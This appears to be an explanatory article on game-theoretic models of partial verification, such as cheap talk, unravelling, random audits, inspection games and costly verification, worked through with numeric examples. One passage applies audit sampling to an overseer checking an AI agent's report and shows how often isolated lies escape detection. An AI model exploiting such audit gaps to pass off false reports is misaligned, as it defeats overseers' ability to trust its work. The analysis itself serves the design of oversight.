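# Partial verification of agents' messages: how limited checking deters strategic lying

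## What happens when a claim cannot be checked, and when it can be proved?

Partial verification is any check on a speaker's claims that covers some claims, some occasions or some lies, but not all. A tax office audits a few of many thousands of returns. An employer tests a job applicant on one of the six skills on her CV. A detective catches some lies and misses others. The speaker knows something that the listener does not and wants him to decide in a particular way, so she has a reason to misrepresent what she knows. How much a limited check weakens that reason depends on what the listener can test, how often and how well.

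Economists have worked on this problem since about 1980, mostly using game theory. They began with two extreme cases, one in which the listener can check nothing and one in which the speaker can prove any true claim. These cases lead to nearly opposite results, and most later work on partial verification starts from one or the other. People who supervise AI agents now face the same problem.

### A seller and a buyer

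A wholesaler describes a product to a shopkeeper. She knows how good it is and he does not. Economists call her the *sender* and him the *receiver*. Her private information is called her *type*, or the *state* when it describes the world rather than herself. Here it is the product's quality, a number x between 0 and 1. The shopkeeper initially considers all values equally likely (a uniform distribution). She sends him a message, and then he decides how much to order.

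An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs such that neither party gains by changing its own strategy alone. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), notes on cheap talk for an MIT course, breaks this into three conditions. First, no type of seller would do better with a different message. Second, the buyer's order is the best one for him, given his beliefs. Third, his beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from the seller's strategy, for every message that she actually uses. The third condition is demanding because it means that the buyer knows how sellers of each quality talk and draws the right conclusion on average, so a seller who hopes to profit from a lie faces a buyer who expects lying.

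*Commitment* is the receiver's ability to bind himself in advance to a rule for checking or deciding. A shopkeeper who can commit can announce that he will send every fifth delivery to a laboratory, and then do so even when he would rather save the fee, whereas one who cannot commit does whatever seems best once he has heard the message. A *mechanism* is a rule of this kind that maps messages and the results of checks to decisions. It is *incentive-compatible* if no type of seller gains by misreporting under it. Wolitzky notes that a receiver who can commit can bring about more outcomes, because his decision need not be the best one for him after the fact. The classic results on cheap talk and on proof assume that neither party can commit.

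### When the buyer can check nothing

*Cheap talk* consists of messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check. The seller of a poor product can say "excellent" as easily as the seller of a good one, so the word is informative only if the two kinds of seller use it differently. There is always an equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which the seller talks the same way whatever the quality and the buyer ignores her.

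*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) answers this question for a partial conflict of interest. In the version that most later work uses, quality x is uniform on [0,1]. The buyer's loss is the squared distance between his order a and the true quality, (a − x)². The seller's loss is (a − x − b)², so she wants an order that exceeds the quality by b, her bias. She does not want an unlimited order, perhaps because a shop with too much unsold stock sends it back and looks for another supplier.

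Suppose that b is 0.1 and that the buyer takes every number literally. A seller whose product has quality 0.5 would then say 0.6. If the buyer learned to subtract 0.1, the seller would say 0.7. Whatever fixed amount the buyer subtracted, the seller would exaggerate by 0.1 more, so the seller cannot convey exact quality in equilibrium.

Coarser messages can. Let the seller say only which of several intervals the quality lies in, and let r < s < t be three neighbouring boundaries. A buyer who hears "between r and s" orders the average quality in that interval, (r + s)/2. After "between s and t" he orders (s + t)/2. Now consider a seller whose quality is exactly s. Her favourite order is s + b. For the boundary to hold she must like the two orders equally well, since otherwise sellers just to one side of s would switch messages. With squared losses, this means that her favourite lies halfway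 between them:

s + b = ½ [(r + s)/2 + (s + t)/2]

Multiplying by four and collecting terms gives

t − s = (s − r) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. Sellers above s prefer the larger order and sellers below s prefer the smaller one, so if the condition holds at the boundary, no other seller gains by reporting a different interval.

The rest is addition. If the lowest interval has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 2N(N − 1)b. That total must equal 1, so

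L = [1 − 2N(N − 1)b] / N

The lowest interval must have a positive length, and so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

For b = 0.1, two intervals give 0.4, which is below 1, and three give 1.2, which is not. L is then 0.3, so the seller says either "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the buyer orders 0.15 or 0.65. A seller at exactly 0.3 would like an order of 0.4, which is halfway between the two. At b = 0.25, even two intervals fail the test, because 4 × 0.25 is not below 1. At this b or higher, only babbling remains, so a seller who wants the order to exceed the right amount by a quarter of the whole range or more can tell the buyer nothing.

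*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the exact intervals for several biases as a benchmark for language models. The rows below for 0.10 and 0.25 follow from the same formulas.

| Seller's bias b | Most intervals possible | Their lengths, from the bottom | Buyer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, then 0.04 longer each time, up to 0.263 | 0.003 |
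| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.170, 0.330, 0.490 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.026 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300, 0.700 | 0.031 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260, 0.740 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.000 | 0.083 |

The intervals widen towards the top. A seller who wants larger orders can be quite precise when she admits the product is poor, but her praise is vague. At b = 0.04, a single message covers every value above 0.51.

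Could some cleverer way of talking do better than intervals? Sobel and Crawford proved that it could not, for a wide class of preferences of which squared losses are one case. The core of the proof is that two different orders in the same equilibrium must lie a minimum distance apart. With squared losses that distance is 2b. The quality at the boundary between two messages is at least as high as the lower order, and the boundary seller's favourite order is higher than her quality by b and halfway between the two orders. Only so many orders fit into the range from 0 to 1 at that spacing. (As Wolitzky points out, the original proof contained an error, in the step which shows that an equilibrium with N intervals implies one with N − 1. Kandori and Kono corrected it in 2019.)

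In these equilibria the buyer knows the seller's strategy and isn't fooled, but her bias leaves him with less detail about the quality. The seller is worse off too. With squared losses, her expected loss is always the buyer's plus b². At b = 0.1, her expected loss is about 0.041 in the two-interval equilibrium, against 0.010 if the buyer knew the quality, so on average she would be better off if he could observe it directly. She can't get the same result by promising to be honest, because once she has seen the quality she would want to shade her report. With these preferences, both the seller and the buyer would therefore pay something for a check.

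The table gives only the most informative equilibrium for each bias, which is a somewhat arbitrary choice. At b = 0.04 there are also equilibria with one, two and three intervals. Sobel and Crawford favoured the equilibrium with the most intervals because both parties prefer it before the seller has learned the quality. Chen, Kartik and Sobel later supported that choice by adding a condition that the seller of the worst product would not gain by revealing its quality if she could. In the uniform case with squared losses, only the most informative equilibrium meets this condition.

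The result also depends on the seller being able to exaggerate slightly. If she must choose from a few widely spaced claims, a modest bias may do no harm. Wolitzky works through a case with only four possible qualities: 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If b is 3/16, the seller of the worst product gains by claiming it is the next one up, since an order of 1/4 is only 1/16 away from her favourite and an order of 0 is 3/16 away. But if b were below 1/8, even the smallest lie would lead to an order further from her favourite than the truth would, so she would tell the truth without any check.

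### When the answer is yes or no

Many sellers care only whether the buyer buys, not how much he orders. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) starts from this situation, with a fixed price and a seller who wants the sale whatever the quality. It also mentions politicians and job candidates. A job candidate wants to be hired regardless of her skills.

Suppose one message led the buyer to buy with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.3. Every seller, good or bad, would send the first. So every message that sellers actually send must lead to the same probability of a sale, and the buyer acts as though he had heard nothing. If he values the product at its quality, which is 0.5 on average, he always buys at a price of 0.4, even when the product is worthless, and never buys at a price of 0.6, even when it is worth 0.95.

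Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*, gives the same argument for a seller who wants the highest possible price from a buyer who pays what he expects the product to be worth. If one message brought a higher price than another, every seller would send it, so all messages bring a price of 0.5. The seller can still convey information that doesn't affect the price. For example, sellers in the top tenth and the bottom tenth of quality might all say "tea" while the rest say "coffee". Average quality is 0.5 in both groups, so the price is the same and no seller gains by lying. Cheap talk can therefore carry information in such cases, but none that moves the buyer's decision for or against the seller.

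A yes-or-no recommendation can inform the buyer even when the seller is biased. Suppose the buyer wants the product whenever its quality is above 0.5, and the seller wants him to buy it whenever the quality is above 0.5 − b, because bad sales hurt her too. With b = 0.1, she says "buy" above 0.4. The average quality behind that advice is 0.7, so he follows it, and he also follows her advice not to buy. The same arithmetic, which restates Smith's in the notation used here, works for every b below 0.5. Communication fails only above that range, where she wants him to buy whatever the quality. At b = 0.3, a bias at which talk about the size of an order conveys nothing, a yes-or-no recommendation still informs the buyer. The result favours the seller, since he buys in 80 cases out of 100, while a fully informed buyer would buy in 50.

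Communication can also survive when the seller has two products and does not care which one she sells. Wolitzky presents an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which the buyer's value for each product, and for buying nothing, is uniform on [0,1]. The seller says which product is better. She has no reason to lie about that, so her comparison can be credible even where praise for a product would not be. The comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

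### When the seller can prove what she says

*Hard evidence* is a message that only certain types of sender can send, so it proves that the sender is one of those types. The seller in the earlier example wants the highest possible price from a buyer who pays a price equal to the quality he expects. With cheap talk, she could not change the price. Suppose she also has a free laboratory certificate that states the exact quality, which she can show or hide but cannot forge.

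*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that the seller will then reveal everything. Economists call the argument *unravelling*. Suppose that all sellers withhold their certificates, so the buyer pays the average, 0.5. A seller with quality 0.8 can do better by showing hers, and so can everyone above 0.5. Only the lower half then stays silent, and a buyer who understands this pays a silent seller 0.25. Sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 now prefer to show their certificates, which lowers the price for a silent seller to 0.125. After ten such steps, the price is less than a thousandth. The steps happen in the buyer's reasoning and need not take place in time. In the end, every seller shows her certificate except possibly the very worst, who has nothing to gain either way.

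Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, condenses the chain into a short proof. If the buyer paid silent sellers some positive price P, only sellers whose product was worth less than P would stay silent. Their products would then be worth less than P on average, so the buyer would be overpaying, which contradicts equilibrium. P must therefore be zero. The outcome is *full learning*, meaning that the receiver learns the sender's type exactly.

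Instead of proving the exact quality or staying silent, a seller may say something true but vague. In Grossman's example, a box may hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. Vague claims unravel just as silence does, and the buyer always assumes the worst quality that fits the claim. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism". He argues that every seller can prove her true quality, so none accepts less than it is worth. Since the buyer is also right on average, the average payment equals the average worth, so no seller gets more than her quality is worth either.

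The contrast with cheap talk is sharp, even though the conflict of interest is the same and the buyer still cannot investigate anything himself. But the argument rests on several assumptions, each of which matters for partial verification.

First, the seller can be vague but never false. Grossman considers claims that the seller backs with a warranty and that a third party could test at no cost after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world does not qualify, because nobody could settle what "best" means. The buyer must also know which way the seller wants to sway him, or he could not tell which reading of her silence is the worst.

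The buyer must also be sceptical and act on what the seller proves. Milgrom notes that Nash equilibrium, a weaker concept that leaves out beliefs, allows an outcome in which the buyer resolves to ignore all reports and the seller therefore makes only empty ones. Milgrom rules this outcome out by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to any report he might receive. Grossman stresses that his buyers have never dealt with the seller before and never will again, so they work out what silence means from her incentives alone, not from experience.

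Full disclosure also requires proof to be free, or close to it. If showing the certificate costs c, a seller shows it only when the gain over silence covers that cost. With uniform quality, the cutoff T solves T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. A fee of 0.1 keeps everyone below 0.2 silent, and at a fee of 0.5 or more nobody proves anything. Jovanovic and Verrecchia first studied such costs in the early 1980s, and how robustly they block unravelling is still an open question. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which lets the cost vary, finds that full disclosure can survive as long as the cost never exceeds the value that the worst information would imply. (In the seller's case the worst product is worth nothing, so any fee is too high.) *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) considers senders whose private information is the age of their data, and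 finds that any positive cost of certification prevents full disclosure because only those with fresh data certify it.

Finally, the buyer must know that the evidence exists, which is perhaps the most demanding assumption. Milgrom concedes that his buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests that the amount of evidence could instead be random and unverifiable, but he does not pursue the idea.

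### When the buyer cannot tell whether evidence exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, did pursue it. He studied company managers who withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. By the logic of unravelling, they should publish. Dye's explanation for their silence is that a manager may have no forecast and cannot prove that she has none.

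In the running example, let the seller have a certificate with probability 1/2. If she has none, she can only stay silent. If she has one, she can show it or pretend to have none. As before there is a cutoff T: sellers with certificates above T show them and the others hide them. Silence now comes from two groups. Sellers without a certificate make up 1/2 of all sellers, and their average quality is 1/2. Sellers who hide one make up T/2 of all sellers, and their average quality is T/2. The buyer pays the average over both groups:

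price of silence = (1/4 + T²/4) / (1/2 + T/2)

A seller at the cutoff must be indifferent between proving T and keeping quiet, so this price equals T. Rearranging gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

Unravelling stops partway. The buyer is suspicious of silent sellers and pays them less than 0.5, but the price does not fall to zero, because many of them have no certificate to hide. All silent sellers receive 0.414, although those hiding a certificate have an average quality of about 0.207 and those who never had one average 0.5. The buyer breaks even on average because underpaying the honest sellers, who do not know their own quality, offsets overpaying those who hide a certificate.

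If p is the probability that the seller has no evidence, the same steps with uniform quality give a cutoff of T = √p / (1 + √p). The cutoff is about 0.24 at p = 0.1 and still 0.09 at p = 0.01, where nine in ten silent sellers are hiding something. Because the cutoff depends on the square root of p, even a small chance that a seller has no evidence lets a much larger share of sellers hide theirs. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) confirms the direction of this effect in a more general setting with one sender, where, for a given cutoff, silence always counts more heavily against the sender when she is more likely to be informed.

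*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) groups Dye's case with models in which the sender holds an unknown number of favourable and unfavourable test results and may show any subset of them. Unravelling fails in all of them because the receiver does not know how much evidence there is, and the sender cannot prove that she has no more.

The theory also leaves some real disclosures unexplained. Smith cites an estimate by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that models of voluntary disclosure cannot account for how often managers announce bad news. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits, and neither motive appears in a model where the seller cares only about today's price.

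### Between the extremes

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) treats cheap talk and provable claims as the two ends of a continuum. A lie costs nothing in cheap talk and is impossible when claims are provable. In most of life it costs something, because the liar may risk an audit and a fine, falsifying the books may take effort, or people may simply dislike lying, as some laboratory experiments suggest. Kartik adds to the Crawford and Sobel setting a cost that rises with the size of the lie. Almost every sender then claims to be better than she is. The receiver expects this and discounts what he hears, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than she is. Low types remain distinguishable, while high types bunch together on the highest claims because they have no room to exaggerate further. Raising the cost brings messages closer to the truth, but the bunching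 at the top persists at any finite cost.

Kartik's cost represents anything that discourages lying. Examining the check itself leads to four kinds of partial verification, which differ in what the receiver sees.

With random audits, the receiver only sometimes tests a claim against the facts, and each such test is an *audit*. The shopkeeper might send one delivery in five to a laboratory and fine the wholesaler if the result contradicts her description. She cares about the *detection probability*, the chance that he both audits a given lie and recognises it as one. Her description is cheap talk if this probability is zero, but if it is one and the fine is large, she is in the same position as Grossman's sellers, who would lose too much by lying. Audits may be *report-independent*, meaning equally likely whatever she says, or he may look harder at claims that seem too good. Kartik's example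 is the taxpayer who faces a random audit, and Ball and Gao trace the wider literature on costly verification to work by Townsend in 1979.

In other cases the receiver can always check, but only one component of the claim. In Ball and Gao's model, a product has several attributes, each good or bad. The buyer hears the seller's message, inspects one attribute of his choice, learns the truth about it and then decides whether to buy. Ball and Gao take this set-up from Glazer and Rubinstein, and justify the limit by a shortage of time or attention. Few people, for example, can go through the full technical specification of a phone. The seller faces no fine and risks only the sale. Milgrom had already considered a related case, in which the seller chooses what to show and the buyer can take in only k facts out of N. The seller presents the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the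 others are no better than the worst of those.

A noisy lie detector tests a statement without checking the facts behind it. The shopkeeper might watch the wholesaler's face, or run her text through a classifier, for signs that she is lying. The detector may miss lies or, in some models, flag true statements. Even when it correctly flags a lie, he learns only that the statement is false, so if she said "quality 0.9", he still has to guess the actual quality. Balbuzanov, and Dziuda and Salas, have studied detectors that catch a lie with a fixed probability, and Sadakane and Tam have studied a receiver who decides whether to pay for one.

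The last kind consists of limits on which types can send which messages, and the receiver does no checking. For example, a wholesaler whose product has failed a safety test cannot produce the safety mark, while one whose product has passed can produce it or leave it off. Green and Laffont introduced this approach to mechanism design in 1986. Kartik describes misreporting in that literature as generally costing either nothing or an infinite amount, depending on who claims what. Both extremes are special cases, since messages are cheap talk if every type can send every message, and claims unravel if every type can make all the statements that are true of it and no others. Dye's model is a third, asymmetric case, in which a seller with a certificate can pass for a seller without one, but not the reverse.

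## How often must claims be checked before lying stops paying?

Suppose that the shopkeeper sends some deliveries to a laboratory and penalises the wholesaler if he catches her lying. Let G be her gain from a lie that he believes and L her loss from a lie that he catches, both measured against what she would get by telling the truth. If the detection probability is p, a lie brings her (1 − p)G − pL on average. Honesty brings zero on the same scale, so lying fails to pay when

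p ≥ G / (G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 0.2, so testing one delivery in five is enough if the laboratory never errs. At exactly 0.2 the sender is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and economists usually assume that she tells the truth. The condition also assumes that she knows p and cares only about her average payoff. It takes less checking to deter a sender who dislikes risk or lying, and more to deter one who underestimates the audit rate, so field evidence is needed to determine how real taxpayers respond.

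A loss of 9 lowers the threshold to 0.1 and a loss of 99 lowers it to 0.01, so a receiver could seemingly save nearly all his audit costs by threatening an enormous penalty. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) traces this argument to Becker and Stigler's work on crime around 1970. Border and Sobel set it aside in their model because the law limits what a tax office or a manager may do to people, and because nobody can pay more than she owns.

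At the other extreme, L is zero and the condition requires p = 1. This case is more common than it may seem, because L is a loss relative to honesty. A job applicant who would be rejected with an honest CV loses nothing if the employer catches her lying and rejects her, so any chance of escaping detection makes the lie worthwhile. L is large for an applicant who would have got the job with an honest CV, because being caught loses her the job.

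### Tests that make mistakes

Laboratories do err. Let a be the share of claims that the receiver audits, d the chance that an audit flags a lie (the hit rate) and f the chance that it flags a true claim (the false-alarm rate). He cannot tell the two kinds of flag apart, so every flagged sender ends up with the same loss L. A liar then expects (1 − ad)G − adL, while an honest sender expects −afL. Honesty is at least as good when

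a ≥ G / [dG + (d − f)L]

For G = 1, L = 4, d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the denominator is 0.8 + 2.8 = 3.6, so he must audit about 28% of claims. With the same hit rate and no false alarms, 25% would be enough. False alarms weaken deterrence because honest claims are sometimes punished too, so lying adds less to the expected penalty.

No audit rate deters lying if the penalty is too small for the quality of the test. Even if the receiver audits every claim, deterrence requires (d − f)L to be at least (1 − d)G, which here means an L of about 0.29 or more. Honest senders also lose from false alarms, in this example 0.28 × 0.1 × 4, or about 0.11 per claim. A penalty ten times as heavy saves the receiver money by cutting the necessary audit rate to 3.5%, but it raises the honest sender's expected loss to about 0.14, because false alarms are rarer but each one hurts her ten times as much.

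### Auditing a sample

Suppose a wholesaler makes 20 claims about her catalogue, and the shopkeeper audits 4 of them, chosen at random after she has committed to all 20. If exactly one claim is false, he has a 4/20, or 20%, chance of finding it. If three are false, the chance that he misses all of them is 16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18, or about 49%, so he has about a 51% chance of finding at least one. The same calculation applies to an overseer who samples the claims in an AI agent's report. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false claim among 20, the overseer would need to audit 19.

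Sampling is thus much better at exposing a habit of lying than an isolated lie. Whether it also deters the habit depends on what happens after the receiver finds a lie. Suppose each lie gains 1 and the penalty is a flat 4 however many lies he finds. If he corrects only the claims he has audited, one lie just breaks even, as before. Three lies keep 2.4 of their gains on average and bring an expected penalty of about 2.0, so they are profitable. If one proven lie instead leads him to reject the entire catalogue, three lies bring 0.49 × 3 − 0.51 × 4, or about −0.56. If he corrects only audited claims but each lie he finds carries a separate penalty, three lies just break even. A flat penalty with piecemeal corrections is the worst of the three arrangements, because once a sender has told one lie, the next adds less to the expected penalty.

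### When the receiver cannot promise to audit

The analysis so far takes the audit rate as given. But a rate that stops all lying also removes the receiver's reason to audit, because every test then confirms what he already believes. Unless he can commit to that rate in advance, he will be tempted to skip audits to save the fee, and a sender who knows this may lie after all.

Game theorists study this problem with the *inspection game*, in which the sender chooses whether to lie and the receiver chooses whether to audit, each without seeing the other's choice. An audit costs the receiver c, and catching a lie saves the receiver a loss of H.

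| | Receiver audits | Receiver does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sender lies | Sender −L, receiver −c | Sender G, receiver −H |
| Sender is honest | Sender 0, receiver −c | Sender 0, receiver 0 |

If c is below H, no pair of fixed choices is stable. The sender lies if the receiver never audits, which makes auditing worthwhile, but constant auditing keeps the sender honest, which makes auditing wasteful. In equilibrium both sides randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. The sender lies with probability c/H, so that the receiver's expected loss from not auditing equals the cost of an audit. The receiver audits with probability G/(G + L), which leaves the sender indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

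When c = 1, H = 10, G = 1 and L = 4, the sender lies 10% of the time and the receiver audits 20% of the time. If the penalty L rises to 9, the audit rate falls to 10%, but the sender still lies 10% of the time because the lying rate depends only on the receiver's costs. Halving the cost of an audit would halve the lying rate and leave the audit rate unchanged.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, drew attention to this result and to the mistake that leads people to expect otherwise. He called it the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which means treating a rational opponent's behaviour as a fixed risk, like the weather. Analysts who make this mistake expect a change in one player's payoffs to change that player's behaviour, but in such an equilibrium it changes the opponent's behaviour instead. Tsebelis found examples in writing on crime and regulation.

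Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that the claim that penalties do not affect lying holds in some cases and not in others. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls the claim misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent, and applies this objection to tax evasion. In the algebra above, if the receiver keeps the fine, raising it by 5 also raises H from 10 to 15, and lying falls from 10% to 6.7%. The claim therefore holds only if the receiver gains nothing from penalties and cannot commit.

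A receiver who can commit to auditing 20% of claims faces no lies and spends 0.2 per claim. Without commitment, he loses 1 per claim on average, either as the fee for an audit or as the expected damage from skipping it. Heavier penalties help him only if he can commit. At L = 9, the committed receiver's cost drops to 0.1 per claim, while the cost without commitment stays at 1.

### Verifying only the bad news

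In the classic contracts, the checker commits to a checking rule in advance, and the problem is to find the cheapest rule. Economists call this problem *costly state verification*, after Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). Townsend wanted to explain why firms borrow at a fixed repayment instead of sharing profits with investors, and why insurance policies don't cover small losses.

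In Townsend's model, a firm knows the return on its project and an investor can learn it only through a costly audit. Before the project starts, they agree on which returns call for an audit and how much the firm pays in each case. The payment must be the same for every unaudited return, since otherwise the firm would always report the one with the lowest payment. For an audited return, the payment plus the cost of the audit must be lower than that fixed sum, or the firm would pay the fixed sum to avoid the audit. Townsend shows that, under some further assumptions, the best such contract calls for audits only when returns fall below a cutoff, because that is when the firm most needs relief. This resembles ordinary debt, where the firm owes a fixed amount and goes through an expensive examination, bankruptcy, if it cannot pay. In insurance, the cutoff becomes a deductible, and the insurer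 examines only losses large enough for a claim.

Unlike the wholesaler, who overstates quality, a borrower gains by understating its return, so low reports are the suspicious ones.

In the schemes described so far, each type of report is either always audited or never audited. In the same article, Townsend showed that this is wasteful. Suppose that a project returns 20 or 100, and that the firm owes 10 after a bad year and 50 after a good one. After a good year, an honest firm keeps 50. If it claims a bad year, it keeps 90 if it escapes an audit and nothing if it is audited. The gain from lying, G, is therefore 40, and the loss if caught, L, is 50. Auditing 40/90 of bad reports, or about 44%, is enough to keep the firm honest if it cares only about average earnings. Auditing all of them would more than double the expense for no benefit. Townsend saw this as a major criticism of his own debt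 contract, though he also noted that bank examiners and corporations do audit partly at random. He could say little about the best random scheme in general, but he observed that if ruin is bad enough for the firm, the audit rate can fall almost to zero, as in Becker's argument.

### Random audits with rebates

Border and Sobel worked out much more of the random case. Their title refers to the Kurosawa film in which brigands demand tribute from a village without knowing how much it has. Searching the village is costly. A tax office faces the same problem with a taxpayer's income. Border and Sobel assume that a search always reveals the truth, that both sides care only about expected wealth, and that the brigands can never take more than the village owns.

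Their numerical example has three levels of wealth and a search cost of 1. The best scheme is as follows.

| Reported wealth | Share of villages | Tribute demanded | Chance of a search | Taken in total if a search confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2.2 | 0 | no search |

A village with 3 keeps 0.8 if it is honest. If it reports 2, it keeps 1 with probability 4/5 and loses everything otherwise, which averages 0.8. If it reports 1, it keeps 2 with probability 2/5 and loses everything otherwise, which also averages 0.8. An honest village with 2 keeps nothing unless the brigands search it, in which case they return the whole tribute. It keeps 0.4 on average, the same as if it reported 1.

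Richer villages pay more and are searched less often, and a village that reports the highest wealth is never searched, because nobody gains by overstating wealth. Border and Sobel prove that this holds for every efficient scheme, meaning one that cannot raise the same revenue with fewer searches.

The refund is the stranger feature, but it helps deter lying. The brigands can charge an honest village with 2 more when they don't search it and less when they do, keeping its average payment the same, so the village is indifferent to the change. But a village with 3 that pretends to have 2 pays the higher tribute when it escapes a search, and it never receives the refund, because a search exposes it. This makes lying less attractive at no cost to the brigands, who can then search less often. In an efficient scheme, a search never leaves an honest village worse off, and it leaves some better off.

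In this example, the scheme brings in 1.1 per village after search costs. If each report led either to a certain search or to none, any efficient scheme would be a flat demand, with the brigands taking everything from villages that could not pay it. Flat demands of 1, 2 and 3 each bring in exactly 1.0, so randomness and refunds together raise revenue by a tenth. If the brigands could also give rewards of any size, they could reduce the chance of searching a middling village almost to zero while paying a huge reward to the few they searched and found honest. Revenue would approach but never reach 1.125. Border and Sobel rule out such schemes on the grounds that nobody would believe the promise.

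Even the modest refund is hard to believe, because the brigands must pay for a search whose result they already know and then give the tribute back. Border and Sobel show that random searches lose their advantage if villagers believe only that brigands take everything they find. In the example, revenue then falls back to 1.0. They suggest, half in jest, that brigands might swear an oath by a vindictive god, or set up a bureaucracy whose officials have reasons of their own to follow the schedule. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, made the bureaucratic idea precise for income tax. A government that hands audit policy to a manager and pays him according to publicly observable totals can do as well as one with full commitment. It could not do as well by committing itself to the same totals without a manager.

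Mookherjee and Png (1989) found that random audits and rewards for truthful taxpayers remain optimal in very general circumstances, even when taxpayers dislike risk. A refund that depends on a random audit is a gamble for an honest taxpayer, but a small gamble does a risk-averse person almost no harm, while even a small refund makes lying noticeably less attractive by comparison. Very large rewards no longer appeal, however, and Border and Sobel did not know whether audit rates must still fall steadily as reported income rises.

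Later models keep the basic structure. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), the auditor faces a large population, chooses a separate audit rate for each possible report and pays a fixed cost per audit. The rates may be fixed in advance or depend on the mix of reports received. The paper also notes that if the penalty does not depend on the sender's true type, an audit need only establish that the report is false, which is often easier than finding out the truth.

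### When refusal is the only penalty

Many decisions involve no fines or refunds, such as when a dean chooses which department gets a new post or a government chooses which town gets a hospital. Every candidate wants the post or hospital and knows how much good it would do there, and the worst that can happen to a liar is not getting it. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, found the best rule for such cases when the receiver can check a candidate before deciding.

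A funding agency has one grant to give to one of two researchers, A and B. The value of funding each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a check costs 0.08 and reveals the true value. If the agency gave the grant to whoever claimed more, both would claim 1. If it always checked the higher claimant and awarded the grant only if the claim was true, both would be honest, but the agency would pay for a check every time.

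The optimal rule picks a favourite, say A, and a threshold, which in this case is 0.4. If B reports less than 0.4, A gets the grant and the agency checks nobody. If B reports more, the agency checks whichever of the two has reported the higher value and gives her the grant if the report is true. (If it is false, the grant goes to the other.)

| Agency's rule | Expected value, less checking costs |
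|---|---|
| Give the grant to either researcher unchecked | 0.500 |
| Always check the higher report | 0.587 |
| Favour A, with a threshold of 0.4 | 0.608 |
| Know both values for free | 0.667 |

The deterrence condition explains why both researchers are honest. If B's value is below 0.4, she gets nothing by telling the truth, so her L is zero and only certain detection will stop her from lying. Detection is certain because the agency always checks a claim that would win her the grant. When B's report is low, A gets the grant whatever she says, so her G is zero and the agency can skip the check. When B's report is high, A can win only by passing a check. Neither researcher would change her report even if she knew the other's.

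To find the threshold, suppose that B reports exactly T. Giving the grant to A unchecked is worth 0.5 on average. Comparing the two and checking the winner is worth (1 + T²)/2 − 0.08, where the first term is the expected value of the larger of A's value and T, and 0.08 is the checking cost. These are equal when T² = 0.16, or T = 0.4. For a general checking cost c, the threshold in this uniform case is the square root of 2c, or 0.2 when c is 0.02.

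The rule sometimes gives the grant to the agent with the lower value. If B's value is 0.35 and A's is 0.1, for example, A still gets it. But Ben-Porath and his co-authors prove that no rule does better on average, and that every optimal rule is essentially a favoured-agent rule or a lottery over several of them. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, later gave a simpler proof that a threshold rule is optimal. Their *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) finds that checking can be similarly limited when a group votes on a project. The receiver verifies a member's claim only if it decides the outcome, since members gain nothing from lies that don't affect the decision.

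The agency checks the favourite least often, so it should lean towards choosing someone who is expensive to check. It should also lean towards someone whose value is likely to be high, or about whom it has little uncertainty. An agent is never worse off as the favourite, but she may gain little from it. Ben-Porath and colleagues construct a case in which the favourite's value averages 1 and is very expensive to check, while her rival's is almost free to check and uniformly distributed between 0.99 and 1.99. The rival nearly always exceeds the threshold of 1, so the favourite gets the prize only slightly more than 1% of the time.

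When there is only one candidate, the receiver compares that candidate with a fallback option instead of a rival. Chen, Hu and Yang (2022) analyze this case in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*. Suppose the agency in the example above could spend the grant elsewhere for a value R. It should fund the lone researcher unchecked if R is at most 0.32. Otherwise it should ignore claims below R + 0.08 and check every claim above that. The agency needs to know how values are distributed to set these thresholds. Chen and colleagues also consider a receiver who knows only each candidate's average value and wants the best guarantee against the worst possible distribution. He should give the prize to the candidate with the highest average without checking, because a check is worthwhile only if he has some idea of how much the candidates vary.

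The agency may also lack the staff to check as often as it would like. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a receiver who divides money among n people but can audit only k of them, and so cannot be sure of catching every liar. The optimal rule uses targeted random audits and distorts the amounts people receive so that they gain less by lying.

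### When the truth comes out too late

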